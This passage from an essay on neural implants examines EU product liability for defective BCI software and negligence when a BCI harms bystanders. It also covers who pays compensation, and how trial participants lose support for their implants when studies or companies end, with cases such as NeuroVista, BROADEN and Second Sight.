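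- **Software is a product.** Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, lists embedded software, stand-alone software and AI systems. The firm that wrote the detector can be liable for it as a component, together with the manufacturer. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.
- **Updates count.** A manufacturer usually escapes liability if the defect appeared after sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply a necessary security update.
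- **Psychological injury counts.** The patient can claim for "medically recognised" damage to psychological health.
- **The court can order disclosure.** If the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer may have to produce its test results and logs.
- **The court can presume a defect or its effect.** It can do so if the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

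The directive covers financial losses only if they result from an injury. To recover his betting losses, the patient would therefore also need a diagnosis such as gambling disorder and evidence that the disorder led to the betting. If he had only become a little more reckless, he would probably not recover the money. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* predicts that European courts will face similar questions about chatbots and social media that contribute to addiction or depression.

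Courts can also find an implant defective without proof that this patient's unit failed. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers or defibrillators has a potential defect, a court can treat every device in the group as defective. Evidence that the update made other patients impulsive could therefore help this patient's claim, but he would still have to show that the update caused his own gambling.

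The manufacturer's one important remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states can restrict this defence. *From user to manufacturer* (Ampovska, 2026) describes a concern that companies will invoke it by relabelling late software faults as hidden defects that existed from the start. The defence should fail here, because doctors already know that stimulation can affect mood and impulse control.

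İpek and colleagues (2026) argue that the directive still suits stable products with identifiable technical defects better than BCIs that keep adapting. They particularly worry about harm from value judgments in the software, such as how much loss of impulse control to accept for better movement. This is a real difficulty, but the directive's test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a court could find software defective even if it worked exactly as its designers intended.

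The directive does not cover malpractice. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that doctors are liable for breaching their own duties, not for technical errors in a device. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in October 2025. The patient's claim against the neurologist therefore depends on national law.

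Much of the detail of his claim against the manufacturer also depends on national law, because each member state has to write the new directive into its own law. Koksal's *New EU Product Liability Directive (PLD)* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline. Ampovska describes a German government draft from December 2025 that follows the directive's wording closely. An industry group wanted Germany to count a modification as substantial only if it increased the risk significantly. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient cannot normally enforce the directive itself against a company.

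### When a hospital becomes a manufacturer

A hospital can also become strictly liable if it substantially changes a device outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into use. In Ampovska's example, a hospital buys AI software to find lung nodules and retrains it on 5,000 of its own scans. The retrained software misses a patient's cancer. The hospital counts as the manufacturer of the changed product and must compensate the patient unless it proves that the defect was in a part it had not changed.

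A neurologist would not cross this line by moving a stimulator's threshold within the approved range or by using the unaltered device for an unapproved condition. A hospital that retrained the stimulator's detector on its own patients' data probably would.

The cases in between are harder. Ampovska applies criteria from the EU's general product safety law: the original risk assessment did not foresee the change, and the change created a new hazard or increased the risk. But the threshold is lower under device law, where anyone who makes a change that may affect compliance counts as the manufacturer. Ampovska also concludes that fitting AI into a clinic's routine in a way that makes it less safe could be enough. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement, in the same article, that someone must transform the product, because a hospital that reviews alerts too slowly may be negligent but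 has not transformed the device.

### When a BCI harms someone else

A BCI could harm someone other than its user. A brain-controlled arm might hit a visitor, or a speech BCI might send colleagues a false accusation that the user never meant to make. Some philosophers think such cases leave a "responsibility gap", in which neither the user nor anyone else fully controlled the act.

In *Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence*, Kiel-Chisholm (2024) presents two views on movements made through a brain-computer interface (BCI). Tom Buller doubts that these movements are intentional actions, because the process that causes them is unreliable. Gerd Grübler replies that people can be responsible for an event without controlling every detail of it.

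*Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (Bublitz, Wolkenstein and colleagues, 2018) applies legal principles, mainly from continental Europe, and finds that users will usually be responsible, even if a computer running a self-learning algorithm controlled the harmful movement. Users can be negligent simply by choosing to use a machine that "may foreseeably produce unforeseeable consequences", just as a dog's owner can be negligent without knowing whom the dog will bite.

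Kiel-Chisholm reaches a similar result under Australian law. In the main example, a driver with brain-controlled prosthetic legs fails to brake at a junction and hits another car. Australian courts hold even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver, so this driver would probably have to meet it too. A court would then ask whether the risk was foreseeable and significant, and whether a reasonable person would have taken precautions. The risk of a crash is plainly both, and the driver could have trained more or used hand controls.

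The example is more persuasive about the legal test than about fault. Kiel-Chisholm's possible causes include a decoder that misses the command to brake, one that mistakes it for a command to accelerate, and one that runs slowly because it is short of power. Training would not prevent most of these failures, but it could teach the driver to expect them. The sensible precaution might then be to avoid driving with the legs.

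A person with ALS may have no way to speak without a BCI, whereas nobody needs to drive with brain-controlled legs. For this reason, and because of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, Bublitz and colleagues suggest reconsidering liability for negligence when a BCI restores a lost ability. They also favour strict liability in civil claims, which would make the same users pay even when they were not at fault. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, could reconcile the two ideas by compensating victims without ruining users financially.

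Somebody can nearly always be held legally responsible, but evidence is often missing. After an accident, it may be impossible to tell whether the person or the BCI started the movement, which Bublitz and colleagues call an "epistemic gap". A log of the decoder's output, its confidence and any confirmation by the user would help. For written messages, the software could also ask the user to approve the text before sending it, although this would be too slow for conversation.

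Preemption could create a more serious gap. If a BCI receives premarket approval, the visitor hit by the arm may be unable to sue its maker over the design. The visitor would then have to sue the paralysed user, who may have done nothing wrong and may have little money.

### Who should pay

Most proposals would reduce the need to find one careless person:

| Proposal | Who pays first | What the patient must still show | Main problem for implants |
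|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for makers | Manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury | The company may have no money |
| Shared liability, with the hospital paying first | Hospital, which can then claim from the manufacturer | That the AI caused the injury | The hospital sees little of what happens at home |
| Compensation fund | Fund that manufacturers pay into | That the implant caused the injury | Nobody knows how many claims to expect |

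The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian national bioethics committees' *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026) compares three approaches to liability when doctors use AI. A "reliance" model protects doctors who follow trustworthy AI, and a "deviance" model holds them fully liable for every decision. Under a "neutral" model, a fund compensates patients regardless of fault. The committees expect most countries to combine these models, for example by letting doctors rely on AI unless something is obviously wrong. Under that rule, the invented neurologist would be protected after installing the update but perhaps not after the second phone call.

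The committees would normally make the hospital pay first and let it recover the money from the manufacturer. The hospital could claim from the doctor only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. This arrangement works well for software that reads scans, because the hospital chooses the software and supervises its use. It is less suitable for a stimulator controlled by the manufacturer's software in the patient's home.

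EU law limits how far countries can extend strict product liability to other businesses. But in 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to make a public hospital pay for burns from a defective heated mattress, whether or not the hospital was at fault. A similar rule for implants should therefore be possible if the hospital can still claim from the manufacturer.

The committees also want a "liability sandbox", in which regulators, developers and clinicians would test liability rules before a country adopts them. They do not explain how the tests would work. Lawyers could run invented cases through several sets of rules and see who paid. This would be cheap and might expose gaps. Finding out whether a rule made doctors more careful or companies less willing to sell implants would be much harder, since it could take years. A test with real patients would also need to guarantee that nobody received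 less compensation than under existing law.

Strict liability for manufacturers is the best starting point for implants, because they control the updates and hold most of the evidence. The EU already has it. In the United States, Congress would first have to narrow the preemption clause, and a bill introduced after *Riegel* to do this never passed. A smaller reform could keep protecting FDA-approved designs but allow claims over harms that neither the manufacturer nor the FDA had assessed.

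A fund could help patients who cannot show any defect. A simple formula gives the amount that each new implant would have to contribute, before running costs:

levy = *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the probability that an implant causes an injury the fund covers, and *c* is the average payment. If *c* is $200,000 and *p* is 0.5%, the levy is $1,000. But *p* could be almost 7%, and the levy about $13,000, even for an injury that nobody suffered in the long-term phase of the adaptive stimulation trial. A fund would therefore need reliable injury records before it could set a fair levy, and it might have to start with a cap on payments.

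Whoever is liable also needs the money to pay. EU device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. American device law has no such general requirement, so a patient who wins against a small BCI company could find that the company has spent its investors' money and cannot pay.

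## Who supports an implant when the trial or the company ends

People may still rely on a company's implants after it goes bankrupt. Many of them will have no injury to sue over, because their devices still work. They need someone to maintain the devices or remove them safely.

### What counts as abandonment

*Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, 2024) defines abandonment as a failure to support the medical needs of patients who, through no fault of their own, lack the medical, technical or financial means to keep an implant safe and effective. Okun and colleagues searched 734 articles and found only seven that addressed the subject, so the definition rests largely on the judgment of eleven experts, two of whom had implants themselves.

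Any of four failures can count:

- The consent process does not tell patients who will provide medical, technical and financial support, or whether anyone will.
- Those responsible do not give reasonable support up to the end of the implant's labelled lifetime.
- Nobody deals with an immediate need, such as an infection or a programming problem, that could make the implant unsafe or less effective.
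- A trial fails, the consent process did not cover later access, and the people running the trial make no reasonable effort to keep the device available to participants who benefit.

Researchers who stop a trial because the device is unsafe or ineffective have not abandoned the participants, as long as they warned them that this could happen, tell them when it does, and help them find standard treatment. In the harder case of "shelving", a patent dispute or a change of business strategy keeps an implant out of use even though it works in a trial, and Okun and colleagues point out that this is legal.

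The definition helps identify neglect but is less useful for deciding who should pay, because it does not specify how much support is "reasonable" or who owes it. An experimental device may also have no labelled lifetime. The expert group included no insurers, although Okun and colleagues think it may be impossible to prevent abandonment without their help.

Over a patient's life, an implant has several needs:

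| Need | Why it arises | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | They run down, and replacing them often takes surgery | Manufacturer and surgeon |
| Programming | Symptoms, medication and brain signals change | Clinic or research team |
| Software | Decoders need retraining, and phones and tablets need compatible updates | Manufacturer |
| Spare parts | Leads, chargers and external processors break | Manufacturer |
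| Trained staff | Few clinics know an experimental implant well | Research centre |
| Safe removal | The implant may cause an infection, stop working or complicate an MRI scan | Surgeon, if someone pays |

An implant may need a new battery soon after a trial ends. A researcher interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* said that stimulation for Tourette's syndrome uses high currents, which drain the battery quickly, and that insurers do not cover a replacement.

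Staff can be even harder to replace. Most hospitals with a cardiology department can look after a pacemaker, but an experimental brain implant may depend on one neurologist or engineer, who might retire or move away. Higgins, Blakely and colleagues (2026) add in *Recommendations on post-trial responsibility in implantable neural device research* that these specialists may hesitate to help former participants once the trial's insurance has ended.

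### Four cases

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. NeuroVista, the American company that developed it, ran the trial in Melbourne, where 15 participants received implants in 2010 and 2011. The warnings helped Leggett manage seizures that had disrupted her life for years. But investors grew worried about the risks and continuing costs, and the company became insolvent in August 2013.

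Nobody had arranged to monitor the implants or replace their batteries. Leggett wanted to keep hers, and later said, "The device and I were one." Her husband offered to buy it, but NeuroVista refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons then removed it.

NeuroVista could have sold Leggett the implant, but owning it would not have given her new batteries or working software. Her doctors had a duty to protect her health, which they could meet by removing the device, but no one had a clear duty to keep it running. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* describes another trial, in which patients had to have their devices removed for lack of money. Some were as determined as Leggett to keep their implants and were willing to take out second mortgages to do so.

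BROADEN, the depression trial mentioned earlier, tested DBS in 90 people, starting in 2008. Its sponsor, St. Jude Medical, stopped the study when six-month results showed no statistically significant advantage over the control group. But 44 participants thought they had benefited and asked to keep their devices.

St. Jude had agreed at the start to pay either for removal or for a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants could not afford. The company, which Abbott later bought, had the money and equipment to do more, but it was obliged to do only what it had promised. *The ethics of explantation* quotes a 2018 commentary which found that most sponsors of brain implant trials paid for neither removal nor a rechargeable battery.

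Autonomic Technologies made a stimulator, implanted behind the cheek rather than in the brain, for cluster headaches, which cause attacks of severe pain. When the company halted its trials in 2019, more than 700 people who had used the device wanted to keep using it. Saver and Saver report that the company would not let users adjust the software, which was its intellectual property. They regained access only after another company bought the rights and the FDA gave the device breakthrough designation. The software's owner could have helped throughout, but the users' doctors, who had a duty of care, had no right to change the program.

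Regulatory approval does not guarantee that a company will keep supporting an implant. Second Sight's Argus II, a retinal implant, gave some blind people a limited form of vision using a camera on a pair of glasses and an external processor. The FDA approved it in 2013 under a humanitarian exemption. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. In February 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs. That August Second Sight merged with another company to form Vivani Medical.

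Second Sight had the parts and, until the layoffs, the engineers. FDA rules required it to report injuries but not to keep making spare parts. Doctors could treat users' eyes but not repair a broken processor. The company had also begun testing a related implant on the brain's visual cortex in six people, so its financial trouble threatened support for those six people too.

### Why participants usually lose in court

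American courts have not recognised a general right to experimental treatment. In 1979 the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients from the law on unapproved drugs, and in 2007 a federal appeals court held that they had no constitutional right to drugs still in trials.

The closest precedents for implants involve Amgen, which stopped testing a Parkinson's drug after disappointing results. The FDA told Amgen it could keep supplying the drug to some participants, but the company declined, and several participants sued. Their consent form said they could choose to continue for another 24 months, and an investigator had told them Amgen would keep providing the drug if it worked.

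A federal court in New York ruled for Amgen in *Suthers v. Amgen* (2005), and so did a federal appeals court in *Abney v. Amgen* (2006). The reasoning went as follows:

1. The consent form was an agreement between the participants and the investigators. Amgen was not a party to it.
2. Amgen had a separate agreement with the university and the investigators. In *Abney*, that agreement made them independent contractors and let Amgen end the trial, so they could not make promises on its behalf.
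3. Amgen itself had made no clear promise to the participants on which they could rely.
4. Amgen had no fiduciary duty to put individual participants first. Protecting them was mainly the job of the investigators and ethics boards.

In *Vinion v. Amgen* (2008), another appeals court upheld the dismissal of similar claims.

In most implant trials, the research team signs the consent form, but the company controls the batteries and software. A participant may therefore have a promise of continued support only from researchers who cannot provide it.

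The Amgen cases do not rule out every claim. In *Abney*, the court was deciding whether to order Amgen to supply the drug while the case continued, and it had doubts about the drug's safety, partly because of brain lesions in primates. A participant with a safe implant that plainly worked would have a better argument about harm. Foulkes and colleagues think courts might decide implant cases differently because the participants are so vulnerable.

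Some courts have enforced promises in consent forms, as a federal appeals court did in *Dahl v. HEM Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Some agreements between sponsors and hospitals also require the sponsor to pay for continuing care. Trial participants could argue that such a clause exists for their benefit, but they would probably need the hospital's help to prove it.

Malpractice claims have a different weakness. If most research teams offer little support after a trial, a team that offers little has not clearly fallen below the profession's usual standard, even when the lack of support harms participants.

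### What the rules leave open

Federal research rules require a consent form to state how long participation is expected to last and when investigators might end it without the participant's agreement. They do not expressly require the form to explain that a company might stop a trial for business reasons. A form that Emory University's ethics board approved for a trial of deep brain stimulation for depression told participants that they or their insurers would pay for all battery replacement surgery. The form probably met the rules, but a participant could easily miss how much the surgeries might cost over twenty years.

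Wilkins and colleagues advise ethics boards to consider who will maintain a BCI after a study ends and what will happen if the manufacturer closes. A board can refuse approval before a trial or withdraw it during one, but afterwards it can do little except threaten to reject future studies by the same people.

Some boards use this power early. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch ethics committees, found that one committee asked a BCI research team to give participants free access after the trial if they wanted it. The study covered only two BCI trials, so it does not show how often committees ask for this.

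The FDA has no clear duty to consider abandonment when it judges whether a device is safe and effective. In its guidance, it recommends that investigators treat urgent medical conditions caused by a study, even after the study ends. This would cover an infection around an implant but might not cover a flat battery.

The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires sponsors and researchers to arrange support before a trial begins for participants who will still need the intervention after the trial, if the trial finds it "beneficial and reasonably safe". Sponsors, researchers, health systems or governments can provide this support.

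This wording is difficult to apply to BROADEN, which did not find a benefit overall, although 44 people believed they had benefited. The Declaration does not specify whose judgment counts, how long support should last or which of the possible providers must pay. It is also an ethical code, so a participant cannot normally enforce it against a company.

*Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies*, published in February 2026, recommends offering post-trial arrangements to every participant, whatever their result. This makes sense because someone whose implant failed may still need surgery or psychological support. The recommendation does not mean that everyone should keep an active device.

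### What participants remember

Disclosure does little to fill these gaps if participants do not understand or remember it. In the research mentioned earlier, about a third of participants did not recall discussing post-trial access. Researchers in a second study interviewed people from five trials of DBS and responsive neurostimulation. Saver and Saver report that a fair number misunderstood how they would move to ordinary care, even though the consent process had covered it. Some were also unsure whether they could keep using the device.

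The researchers suspected that participants had focused on their symptoms and the hope of relief. Interviews cannot show how clear the original explanations were, so some of the blame may lie with the researchers rather than the participants' memories.

### Who would pay, and what would survive a bankruptcy

The main remedies differ in who pays and in what would be left if the company failed:

| Remedy | Who pays | After a bankruptcy |
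|---|---|---|
| Escrow, bond or insurance policy | Sponsor, in advance | Money remains if it is legally separate from the company |
| Interoperable parts | Manufacturers, through design costs | Another company could supply replacements |
| Access to software | Sponsor at first, then whoever takes over | Depends on the licence and on finding someone to maintain the code |
| Health insurance | Insurers or the public | Payment can continue, but there may be nothing to buy |
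| Funder's conditions | Funder or sponsor | A plan helps only if money backs it |
| Central fund | Government, industry or both | Money remains, but not the company's expertise |

Saver and Saver want ethics boards to require a bond, insurance or a separate account before a trial begins, unless the board justifies an exception in writing. The sponsor would pay while it still had investors' money. A simple formula gives the amount needed for each participant:

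reserve = *c* × (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᵀ) / *r*

Here *c* is the yearly cost of support, *r* is the fund's yearly return after inflation, and *T* is the number of years. If support costs $10,000 a year and the fund earns 3%, twenty years of support would need about $149,000 per participant, or $3 million for a trial of 20 people. Fifty years would need about $257,000 each. These costs are invented, but they suggest that a company that can raise $200 million for a pivotal trial, as Synchron did, could promise decades of support without being ruined.

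The formula is less reassuring for very small trials, because an engineer who understands the software might cost $200,000 a year whether five people or fifty have the implant. Money also cannot buy expertise that no longer exists, though Saver and Saver argue that participants could still spend the money on standard treatment, which would help many people with epilepsy but might be a poor substitute for a BCI that someone uses to speak.

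Saver and Saver want common standards for parts such as batteries. These standards would help another company take over the hardware, but they would help less with a decoder, which depends on the original company's software and the user's own recordings. To let others maintain the decoder, the sponsor could deposit its code, programming tools and instructions with a third party, and license a hospital to use them if support ended.

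A hospital should get its licence before the trial begins, because US bankruptcy law generally lets someone who already holds a licence to patents, copyrights or trade secrets keep using them. Companies may resist because they prefer to keep their intellectual property free of such claims in case they need it to repay creditors. The hospital would also need staff who could maintain the software, and might need FDA permission to change it.

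Sometimes a company is sold instead of closing, and the buyer may not want to support old implants. Saver and Saver therefore suggest that ethics boards and funders consider requiring "legacy programs", with funding for continued access after a sale.

Insurance could spread the cost among far more people. US insurers may decide that maintaining an experimental device is not "medically necessary", according to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*. A working group at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) suggested that public programmes such as Medicare guarantee coverage between the end of a study and FDA approval. This would help people whose implants were on their way to approval, but it is unclear when coverage would end for a device that was never approved, like the one in BROADEN.

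When NeuroPace ran into financial trouble while developing its epilepsy implant, nobody had settled who would support the trial participants. The company asked others to help, but academic hospitals and insurers would not pay. NeuroPace eventually donated the devices, and doctors agreed to treat uninsured participants for free. The hospitals promised only to try to find those participants free or cheaper care.

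Interviewees in *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships* wanted companies, researchers and doctors to coordinate long-term care. The study warns that sharing this responsibility can let each group leave it to the others. A separate fund with a named administrator would reduce this risk.

Funders can insist on a plan before they award a grant. Some NIH grants for brain implant trials require a section on patients' long-term care, but the agency has little power once researchers have spent the money. Foulkes and colleagues cite an international survey in which 88% of investigators had included post-trial plans in their ethics applications and 77% had put them in consent agreements. These figures seem inconsistent with their statement that participants "almost always" lose access to maintenance, but both could be true if many of the plans leave participants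 to pay.

Higgins and colleagues suggest a central fund for maintenance and repairs that Australia's public health system does not cover. It would particularly help university researchers and start-ups, because they may be unable to set aside enough money. But if taxpayers financed the fund, a company could keep the profits from a successful implant while the public paid to support its failed ones. Requiring sponsors to contribute would reduce this problem.

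### The case against open-ended duties

Saver and Saver support advance funding but oppose an unlimited duty to keep every device running. They argue that participants deserve something in return for the risks they take, but that this could be help with standard treatment. Money spent on participants is also unavailable for other patients with the same illness, some of whom may have wanted to join the trial but lived too far away.

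Some participants may also be wrong about the benefit. A person with depression might improve for other reasons and credit the implant. If the overall evidence shows that a device does not work, keeping a factory and software team going for a few users could be a poor use of money. Having to support the device could also tie a company to its first design when a better one was available. The cost might discourage companies from starting a trial, as might stricter rules for brain implants in general.

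During a trial, researchers follow a protocol and often report to an independent safety board. That supervision may end with the trial, but the company can still face injury claims from people who continue to use the device.

Some participants in the interview research agreed that a volunteer who knowingly accepts a trial without later support should not be able to demand it afterwards. This argument depends on people having understood the terms, and the recall studies give good reason to doubt that many did. It is also harder to accept when the trial ended because the company planned badly, since the participant took the risk of surgery and the study may have produced little useful knowledge.

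A limited duty could meet most of these objections. The sponsor would always pay for safe removal and a transition period, and would pay for longer support if the participant clearly benefited and had no good alternative. Saver and Saver propose writing the grounds for withdrawing support into the protocol and having independent experts review any decision based on safety or effectiveness. Those experts could also test whether a participant benefits, for example by comparing symptoms with stimulation on and off where this was safe.

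### Rules and commitments in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent measures are advice. Higgins and colleagues published 11 recommendations for Australia in June 2026, after two workshops and a survey of an expert panel. All 11 passed the 80% threshold for agreement. Under these recommendations, ethics committees would examine what happens if a company discontinues a device, who will maintain it and what the trial's insurance covers afterwards. The panel included disability advocates but nobody who had used a neural implant, and it could not agree on exactly what researchers must disclose.

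Australia's revised national statement on research ethics, dated 2025 and effective in 2026, has more force. It requires researchers to tell participants about developments that could affect their decision to stay in a trial. Higgins and colleagues think these developments should include changes to the trial's funding or the company's commercial strategy. Such a warning might have given Leggett more time to prepare, but it would not have paid for her batteries.

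EU device law requires a trial plan to include procedures for following participants after the trial ends or stops early. For implants, the only stated minimum is that the sponsor can trace them. In Britain, the Regulatory Horizons Council recommended in 2022 that the MHRA consider requiring manufacturers applying for approval to show how they will manage long-term implants. Such a requirement would deal with cases like Second Sight's better than a rule that covered only trials.

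The drug company Roche revised its global policy on continued access in 2025. Foulkes and colleagues report that Roche decides early what participants will need, puts the scope and duration of access in the protocol, and chooses trial sites partly by whether they can continue basic services. A BCI company could copy this approach, but it would also have to cover surgery, programming and software. A company can change its own policy more easily than it can change a contract.

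For current BCI trials, including those run by Neuralink and Paradromics, the important details about support are in the protocol, the consent form and the company's agreement with each hospital. After the Amgen rulings, a volunteer should ask for a promise, signed by the company itself, that specifies how long support will last, who will maintain the decoder, and where the money will come from if the company closes.
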